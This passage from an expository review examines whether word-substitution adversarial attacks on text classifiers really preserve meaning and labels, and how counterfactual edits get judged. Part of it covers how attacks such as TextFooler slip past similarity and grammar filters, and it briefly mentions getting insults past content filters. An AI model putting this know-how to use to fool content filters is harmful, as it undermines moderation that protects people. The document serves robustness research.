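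Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions scored above 5 in context. Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if all its substitutions are valid. If a share p of single substitutions is valid, an attack that makes i substitutions has a probability of about pⁱ of being valid. With p = 0.24, that is 6% for two substitutions and 1.4% for three. Based on the number of words each attack changed, they estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning.

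This figure is an estimate rather than a count, because nobody rated the complete texts. It assumes that the substitutions are independent, although Hauser and colleagues argue that this assumption favors the attacks. More importantly, the workers judged meaning, and an edit can change a review's meaning without changing its sentiment.

### How bad substitutions pass the filters

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined where the bad substitutions come from. Many words have several senses, each with its own synonyms. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" could become "commend", but "urge" is a synonym for a different sense, as in recommending that someone stay at home. PWWS does not distinguish between senses. Of 26,600 words it replaced in news texts, 20.2% received a synonym in the right sense and 75.4% a synonym in the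 wrong one. Most of the rest were replaced with another form of the same word. These shares are approximate because a program identified the sense of each word.

Other attacks find substitutes without a dictionary. TextFooler takes them from the words closest to the original in a set of word embeddings. Chiang and Lee looked at the 30 nearest neighbours of each attacked word in these embeddings and found that, on average, only about one was a WordNet synonym in any sense. Attacks such as BAE and BERT-Attack use BERT to predict which words would fit in the sentence. This keeps the text fluent but can change its meaning, because "riveting" and "tedious" fit equally well in "The film is ...".

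Attacks then use similarity scores to remove bad candidates. Chiang and Lee tested how well the similarity of two word embeddings separates synonyms in the right sense from other replacements, using a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Embedding similarity scored 0.98 against antonyms but only 0.63 against synonyms in the wrong sense. It scored 0.43 against other forms of the same word, so a stricter threshold tends to favour changes such as "film" to "films" over true synonyms.

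Similarity scores for whole sentences were even less useful. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in a news text with random common words, the score generally stayed above 0.80, while the minimum score that attacks require is often about 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. The models that compute these scores mostly did not learn to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words.

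Hauser and colleagues found another weakness in TextFooler's sentence check. It compares each new version of the text with the previous one, so the text can drift far from the original in small steps. When they compared every version with the original, at the same threshold, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news topics and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews.

### Judgements of the label

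Other studies asked readers to label the edited texts. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about the output of nine word-substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers. Each person labelled five edited and five original reviews in random order, and never saw two versions of the same review. Readers gave the original label to 71.9% of the edited texts.

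The study concludes that people would put the other 28.1% in a different class. But readers also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.2% of the unedited reviews. Suppose that readers give the true label 88.8% of the time whether or not a text is edited, and let s be the share of edits that changed the label. Then

0.719 = 0.888(1 − s) + 0.112s,

which gives s ≈ 0.22. The real share may be lower still, because readers found the edited texts less clear and may have guessed more often.

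The table compares these labels with Hauser and colleagues' ratings for the four attacks in both studies.

| Attack | Meaning of word pair (1–7) | Meaning in context (1–7) | Edited texts given the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 71.1% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 55.4% |

Attacks that changed the meaning more also preserved the original label less often, but the label was much more likely to survive than the meaning. Readers chose the original label for 85.9% of TextFooler's edited reviews and 88.8% of unedited reviews, a difference that could be due to chance. For BAE, readers were only slightly more accurate than random guessing, either because many edits reversed the sentiment or because they left it unclear.

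Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked whether people could write better adversarial examples than programs. Crowd workers tried to fool RoBERTa on 170 IMDB reviews by replacing single words, and saw the model's prediction after each change. They were told to keep the meaning and grammar intact. Four programs attacked the same reviews, and other people then rated the sentiment of all the results. The table's last column is the success rate multiplied by the share of successful edits that kept the sentiment.

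| Attacker | Success rate | Sentiment kept, successful edits | Sentiment kept, failed edits | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 90% | 28% |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.2% | 86% | 98% | 33% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 97% | 35% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | No failures | 82% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | Only one failure | 92% |

The valid rates are approximate because the researchers left out texts with an exactly neutral average rating. Even so, TextFooler's success rate hardly changes after the correction. One of its edits reversed the meaning of a phrase by changing "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", but raters still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment score, evidently because the rest of the text made the writer's opinion clear.

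Edits that fooled the model were less likely to have kept the sentiment than edits that failed. This is expected of a good classifier, which will usually change its prediction when an edit reverses the sentiment, and the attacker then counts that edit as a success. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the share of apparent successes that may have changed the correct label. Fixed edits avoid this selection because they are not chosen for fooling the model. This may be one reason why Romanou and colleagues found so few edits that lost crucial information when they checked recent ones, including paraphrases by a language model.

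The most quoted figure on invalid attacks comes from *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), in which Wang, Xu and colleagues built a benchmark by attacking models on a standard collection of language tasks. They report that around 90% of the attacks' outputs changed the meaning or misled human annotators, but their own breakdown does not support this. For word-level attacks on sentiment, they discarded 62% of the outputs because the edits did not also fool two other models, and 16% because too many words had changed. Human annotators saw only the remaining 22%.

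Five workers labelled each of these texts, and Wang and colleagues kept a text as valid if at least four agreed on the original label. Of the texts, 47% were valid, 36% failed because the workers disagreed too much, and 18% failed because they agreed on a different label. Only 29% of the inference pairs from MNLI were valid, perhaps because changing one word can more easily alter how two sentences relate than whether a review is favourable.

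The type of edit made a large difference. On sentiment, 78% of the texts with deliberate typos passed the readers' check, compared with 37% of those edited by TextFooler. The TextFooler figure is far below the 93% in Mozes and colleagues' study, but the two figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues required readers to agree almost unanimously and used single sentences, where one word matters more than in a long review. Their readers also saw only edits that had fooled three models, and an edit that really changes the sentiment is likely to change all three predictions.

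### Valid attacks under strict filters

Morris and colleagues tried to remove the invalid edits automatically. In a stricter version of TextFooler, they raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and added a grammar checker. They chose both thresholds by asking people which substitutions kept the meaning. On three sets of reviews, the average rating for meaning rose from 3.1–3.4 to about 4. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15% across five datasets.

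In ten randomly chosen attempts, the original TextFooler succeeded nine times and the stricter version once. Both versions succeeded on one review, which praises a film for "some clever bits". The original replaced "bits" with "smithereens", and the stricter version replaced it with "traits".

Strict filters also reject good edits, and Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted many substitutions that scored below the new thresholds, so the fall in the success rate does not mean that 80% of the original attacks were invalid. The true rate of valid attacks probably lies between the two versions' results, and it depends on whether "valid" means keeping the meaning or only the label.

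The grammar checker also misses many errors. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.4 verbs per text into the wrong form, and the checker reported about one error. They observed that the stricter TextFooler often makes such changes. A wrong verb ending is clumsy but seldom changes the sentiment or topic, so many of these texts are still adversarial examples in the narrow sense.

Models still fail on some edits that human readers have approved. Wang and colleagues tested DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT that they had not used to create the attacks. It averaged 92.7% on the unedited tasks and 65.1% on the approved TextFooler edits. The lower score shows that valid edits can mislead a model they were not designed for. It does not estimate how often attacks succeed, because the researchers had selected edits that fooled other models.

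Invalid edits can also harm training. If a researcher adds the "baffling" review to the training data with its old label, the model learns to label it positive. When Morris and colleagues added TextFooler's examples to BERT's training data, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell slightly, while the stricter version's examples raised it slightly. Neither set made the model significantly more robust.

### Texts that look altered

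An edit that keeps a text's label can still make the text look strange. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, readers suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the edited texts and 21.4% of the originals. Yes-or-no answers don't show how sure readers were, so for *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras collected ratings from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text without computer changes) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Original film reviews averaged 2.05 and edited ones 2.42, a much smaller gap than the earlier survey suggests.

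If only ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, readers suspected 27% of the edited reviews and 17% of the originals. If every rating above 1 counts, they suspected 71% and 61%. The ratings barely correlated with standard measures of similarity to the original, so filtering edits by these measures is unlikely to make them less noticeable.

Tonni and colleagues also trained a program to predict the ratings and used it to reject suspicious edits during a TextFooler attack. They tried this on 23 reviews for which TextFooler's edits had looked especially suspicious. In 18 cases, most readers thought the new version looked more like human writing than the one TextFooler had produced without the program.

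A phishing email has to get past a spam filter and then convince its recipient, so odd wording may ruin it. Someone trying to get an insult past a content filter may not care if it reads badly, as long as people still understand it as an insult. If an edit makes the text harmless, the filter should let it through.

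## Counterfactuals that change only the model's prediction

The opposite mistake is to call an edit a valid counterfactual because it changed a classifier's label, even though readers would keep the old one. For example, if an edit to a positive review produces "The movie is riveting" and the classifier switches to negative, the developers of a counterfactual generator may record a success, but the edit is an adversarial example.

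### Three scores for the same edits

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 100 positive reviews. A program edits each one to make it negative, and then the classifier and a panel of readers both label the edited reviews.

| | Classifier: negative | Classifier: positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers: negative | 52 | 4 | 56 |
| Readers: positive | 28 | 16 | 44 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The classifier changed its answer on 80 of the 100 edited reviews, so the label flip rate is 80%, but the gold label changed on only 56. Readers and the classifier agree on 68 reviews, calling 52 negative and 16 positive. The 28 reviews that only the classifier calls negative are adversarial examples, and they make up 35% of the apparent successes. The 4 that only the readers call negative are over-stable failures of the classifier, but they count as failures of the program in the flip rate.

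The classifier's flip rate can match the readers' rate even if the two disagree about individual texts. If, out of 100 edited texts, both labeled 40 negative, only the readers labeled another 20 negative, and only the classifier labeled a different 20 negative, each rate would be 60%, but they would disagree about 40 texts.

### Why the smallest edit is often a model error

An editor may have to rewrite several favourable remarks before readers see a positive review as negative, but changing one word may be enough to exploit a weakness in the classifier. A search that favours small edits and stops at the first one that changes the prediction, as MiCE's does, is therefore likely to find such a weakness before it finds an edit that changes the review's sentiment for readers.

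Suppose the search tests 50 edits that leave the gold label unchanged before it reaches one that reverses it. If the classifier mislabels each of the 50 with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that the search stops too early is

1 − (1 − e)⁵⁰.

If a search tries 50 edits that leave a text's true label unchanged, and errors are independent, the chance that at least one edit fools the classifier is 39% for a classifier that errs on 1% of such edits and 92% for one that errs on 5%. Real errors tend to cluster on similar edits, which lowers these figures. Fifty attempts is a realistic number, since MiCE's first round alone tests 60 versions of a text.

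*CREST* (2023), which introduced an alternative to MiCE, reports a small human evaluation in which two annotators rated edits of 50 film reviews and two others rated edits of 50 inference pairs. They found hand-written counterfactuals more valid than those from either method, and CREST's more valid than MiCE's.

### Circular flip rates

Ross and colleagues reported that MiCE changed the prediction for every IMDB review, but they measured this with the same classifier that had guided the search. The score therefore mainly measures how well the search works. It may even rise as the classifier gets worse, because a weak classifier's predictions are easier to change.

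A second classifier removes the direct circularity, but it may share the first one's faults. If many training reviews end with a score out of ten, two classifiers trained on them may both rely on that score and therefore agree on wrong labels.

The definition of the flip rate also varies. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, compare the scoring model's label for each edit with the gold label of the original:

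label flip rate = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(cᵢ) ≠ O(xᵢ)].

Other studies compare f(cᵢ) with f(xᵢ), the model's own label for the original. The first formula counts an unchanged text as a flip whenever the model mislabels it. Under that formula, a program that returned every news story unedited would have a flip rate of 20% if the scoring model were 80% accurate. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang and colleagues found that language models returned an average of 6.7% of the texts in a topic task unchanged.

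### Choosing a judge

*Truth or Twist?* examines which model should serve as the judge, the model that labels the edits. The generator is the language model that writes them. The judge can be the generator itself, another model from the same family, or an independent model, with or without fine-tuning on the task. It can also be a distilled model, which has the generator's architecture but was trained on a stronger model's outputs.

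Five generators from the Qwen and Llama families edited news stories, film reviews and inference pairs, using two prompting methods. Fifteen judges labelled the results, and 90 native English speakers labelled samples of 45 edits. The table shows the flip rates for the generator Qwen2.5-14B with one of these methods.

| Who labels the edits | News topics | Film reviews | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
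| Qwen2.5-14B, the generator | 57.8% | 93.3% | 84.4% |
| Distilled version of Qwen2.5-14B | 63.8% | 95.6% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, same family | 68.9% | 97.8% | 80.0% |
| BERT, independent and fine-tuned | 26.7% | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| Phi-4, independent, not fine-tuned | 71.1% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| People | 84.4% | 57.8% | 100% |

The 45 edits to film reviews changed BERT's label in 39 cases and human readers' label in only 26. At least 13 edits therefore changed BERT's label but not the readers'. For Qwen2.5-72B, the number was at least 18.

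The judges' errors must lean towards the generator's target label, perhaps because a few inserted words were enough to change their predictions. With two labels, random errors would pull a true rate of 58% towards 50%, not up to 87%. Errors by the readers could account for some of the gap, since they would pull a higher true rate down towards 50%. But if BERT's 87% were correct, the readers would have to be wrong about 39% of the time.

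On news and inference, the judges found fewer changes than people did. The gap was largest for BERT, which found less than a third as many changed topics as people did, even though it scored about 95% on ordinary news stories, the best result of any judge. A high score on unedited texts is therefore a poor reason to choose a judge.

Across all generators, methods and tasks, independent judges without fine-tuning came closest to people about twice as often as they came furthest away. The reverse was true of fine-tuned judges. Wang and colleagues suggest that judges trained on the dataset, or similar to the generator, carry over its biases. Even the best judges differed from people by an average of 22.78 points. The evidence for this gap is stronger than the evidence for the ranking of judges, because many judges were only a few points apart on samples of 45 texts. The study compares rates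 rather than labels for individual texts, so a judge could match people's rate while choosing different texts.

The human labels have weaknesses too. People gave a new label to every sampled inference edit from all five generators, which is hard to believe when SNLI's own annotators were unanimous on only 58% of ordinary pairs. The participants' agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their instructions described the study as one about simulating a model's behaviour, which may have influenced their answers. (The reported numbers also don't add up. Ninety people with 15 texts each supply 1,350 labels, which is only one for each edit in the results, although the study describes at least two.)

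Some edited texts have no clear label. To turn a baseball report into business news, Llama3-70B wrote that the pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals in 8 1/3 quarters" and helped his team end a losing streak "in the stock market". A distilled model used as a judge was initially uncertain, then labelled the text as business. Wang and colleagues suggest that readers might recognise Johnson and ignore the business terms, or that the terms might mislead them.

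### When a changed prediction is enough

An edit that changes only the model's prediction can still be a good explanation, because it shows what the model responds to. MiCE's change from "7/10" to "4/10", for example, left the review overwhelmingly positive. Ross and colleagues examined 902 reviews for which MiCE needed to change at most 5% of the words. To change the prediction to "negative", MiCE removed scores such as "10/10" and "8/10" unusually often and inserted low ones. The classifier had apparently learned to rely on the score more than on the text of the review.

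However, a single edit of this kind may reveal little about how a model behaves in general. BERT changed its prediction when "film" became "films", but that shows only how it behaved on one sentence. The film scores were informative because they showed a pattern across hundreds of edits.

When a language model explains its own prediction, the same model must generate the edit and judge whether it changes the prediction. Kalyvas and colleagues call the flip rate in this setting "faithfulness". In one of their illustrations, a model wrongly predicts that "An animal is running outside" entails that a dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field. The model then changes "animal" to "cat" and answers that there is no entailment. As in the story about Mark's flights, the edit corrects the model's answer without changing the gold label.

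A flip alone doesn't show that the edit targeted sensible evidence, since a model could rewrite the whole text. Kalyvas and colleagues therefore compared the edits with words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the original label. Their measure is

precision = edits inside the marked evidence / all edits.

If a model changes four words and annotators had marked three of them, the score is 0.75. The table gives averages over three ways of prompting, for the smallest and largest model in each family.

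| Task and family | Flip rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama | 4% → 89% | 0.33 → 0.50 |
| Film reviews, Qwen | 12% → 87% | 0.30 → 0.59 |
| Inference, Llama | 20% → 89% | 0.26 → 0.51 |
| Inference, Qwen | 51% → 94% | 0.34 → 0.50 |

The largest models usually changed their own predictions, but 40% to 50% of their edits fell outside the text that annotators had marked as evidence. Some of those edits may be unnecessary, while others may show that the model relies on words that people consider irrelevant. For example, if a classifier relies on film scores but annotators marked only the reviewer's opinions, an accurate explanation of the classifier would do badly on this measure.

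Edited texts still need human labels, because an edit can count toward precision without changing the correct label. For example, changing "riveting" to "captivating" alters a marked word but leaves the review positive. Precision also depends on how much of the text the annotators marked. If they marked 30%, edits at random places would score about 0.30, close to the results of the smallest models.

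### Wrong labels in tests and training data

Edits that change only the prediction distort the scores in a robustness test. Suppose a tester takes the 80 apparent successes from the invented example and records "negative" as the correct answer for each. A model that always agrees with the readers scores only 65%, because the readers judged 52 of the 80 texts negative. The flawed classifier that helped to select the edits scores 100%, and another classifier with the same shortcut may also outscore the model that agrees with the readers.

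If the same 80 reviews were used as training data, 28 of their labels would be wrong, all copied from the old model's errors. The effect on training in practice is less clear. Wang and colleagues trained BERT on 500 original texts plus edited versions labelled by various judges. For film reviews, accuracy on edits labelled by people rose from 51.6% to between 52.3% and 60.0%, depending on the generator and judge, even though the judges had found too many changes. Enough of the labels were apparently right for the extra data to help.

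On news, accuracy on ordinary stories rose in all 35 combinations of generator and judge, but accuracy on edits that people had labelled fell in all 35, from 30.7% to between 23.5% and 30.1%. The judges had mostly missed changes that people saw, so many edits probably entered the training data labelled with their original topic. The falls are small and all 35 comparisons use the same baseline, but a test on ordinary stories alone would have shown only improvement.

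*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* describes edits that fit this category more closely. Language models edited short texts in six languages, but they often revised too little, changing a classifier's predicted topic but not the true one. In Swahili, 85% to 91% of the edits changed the prediction. When Wang and colleagues added edits in all six languages to the training data, with labels from the models that had written them, accuracy on Swahili fell from 78.8% to between 70.7% and 76.8%. Other faults, such as answers in the wrong language, also contributed.

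### Changing one label and keeping the others

Some tasks assign several labels to one text. Aspect-based sentiment analysis asks for the opinion on each feature of a product, so "The battery lasts all day, but the screen is dull" is positive about the battery and negative about the screen. Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, require an edit to change the label of one target aspect a* and leave the rest alone:

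f(x′, a*) = y′, and f(x′, a) = O(x, a) for every other aspect a.

Changing "lasts all day" to "drains quickly" meets both conditions. Changing "It is easy to use and has a good display" to "It is a bad laptop and has a good display" does not, because the new sentence is negative overall but omits how easy the laptop is to use. The method is also meant to reject contradictions such as "The trackpad is poor and smooth".

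With all its checks, the method changed the target label in 92.4% of the edits it kept, and the other labels stayed the same in 91.1%. When Rafiuddin and colleagues removed the check on other aspects, the flip rate for the target label rose to 94.1%, but the other labels stayed the same in only 69.6%, so comparing flip rates alone would favor the worse version.

The formula for this check uses the classifier f on both sides, and the study reports no human labels for the edits. The extra condition catches edits that change too much, but not edits that only fool the classifier. In the robustness test that the researchers built from the edits, the best of four models changed its answer for the target aspect in 72.1% of cases. Some of its apparent failures may be correct answers to edits that had not changed the opinion.

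### Labelling edits in pairs

Asking people about every edit is expensive. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, had human labels for 100 edits and used them to train a second classifier h, which labelled about 900 more. An ordinary classifier sees only the edited text. This one also receives the original and its gold label:

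y′ = h(x, c, O(x)).

Because the pairwise classifier receives both the original and the edited text, it can learn the effect of the edit. If "This movie is great" becomes "This movie is supposed to be great", an ordinary classifier may still predict "positive" because of the word "great". The pairwise classifier can learn from a few examples that adding "supposed to be" tends to reverse a favourable opinion. A fuller version also receives the ordinary classifier's predictions for both texts, so it can learn where those predictions are wrong.

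Balashankar and colleagues compared this with two assumptions that take less work. One is that an edit keeps the old label unless it adds a negation, and the other is that the ordinary classifier labels the edited text correctly. These correspond to the two confusions between adversarial and counterfactual examples. The table shows the error rates of sentiment classifiers trained on short film reviews plus about 1,000 edits, then tested on other reviews. The last column uses the edited IMDB reviews of Kaushik and colleagues.

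| Labels for the added edits | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | Edited IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits added | 9.2% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| Old label assumed | 11.3% | 15.9% | 21.5% | 13.8% |
| Ordinary classifier trusted | 9.3% | 15.8% | 20.5% | 13.8% |
| Pairwise classifier, fuller version | 7.2% | 13.1% | 17.2% | 10.3% |
| The same, with edits chosen for uncertainty | 7.2% | 10.4% | 12.9% | 9.9% |

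Under either assumption, adding the edits made the classifier slightly worse on all four tests. Adding them with pairwise labels improved it, and the improvement was larger on most tests when the researchers generated edits that the pairwise classifier was uncertain about. On new edits of the same kinds as those in training, the final classifier did about as well as one trained entirely on human labels.

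The method has been shown to work only on two binary classification tasks, sentiment and paraphrase, and with eight kinds of edit from one generator. When the researchers removed one kind of edit from the pairwise classifier's training, the final error on that kind barely rose. When they also removed it from the final classifier's training, the error reached 5% to 13%, compared with about 2% for the full method. They warn that the automatic labels may drift from human judgement, and they did not test the method on edits that annotators often disagree about.
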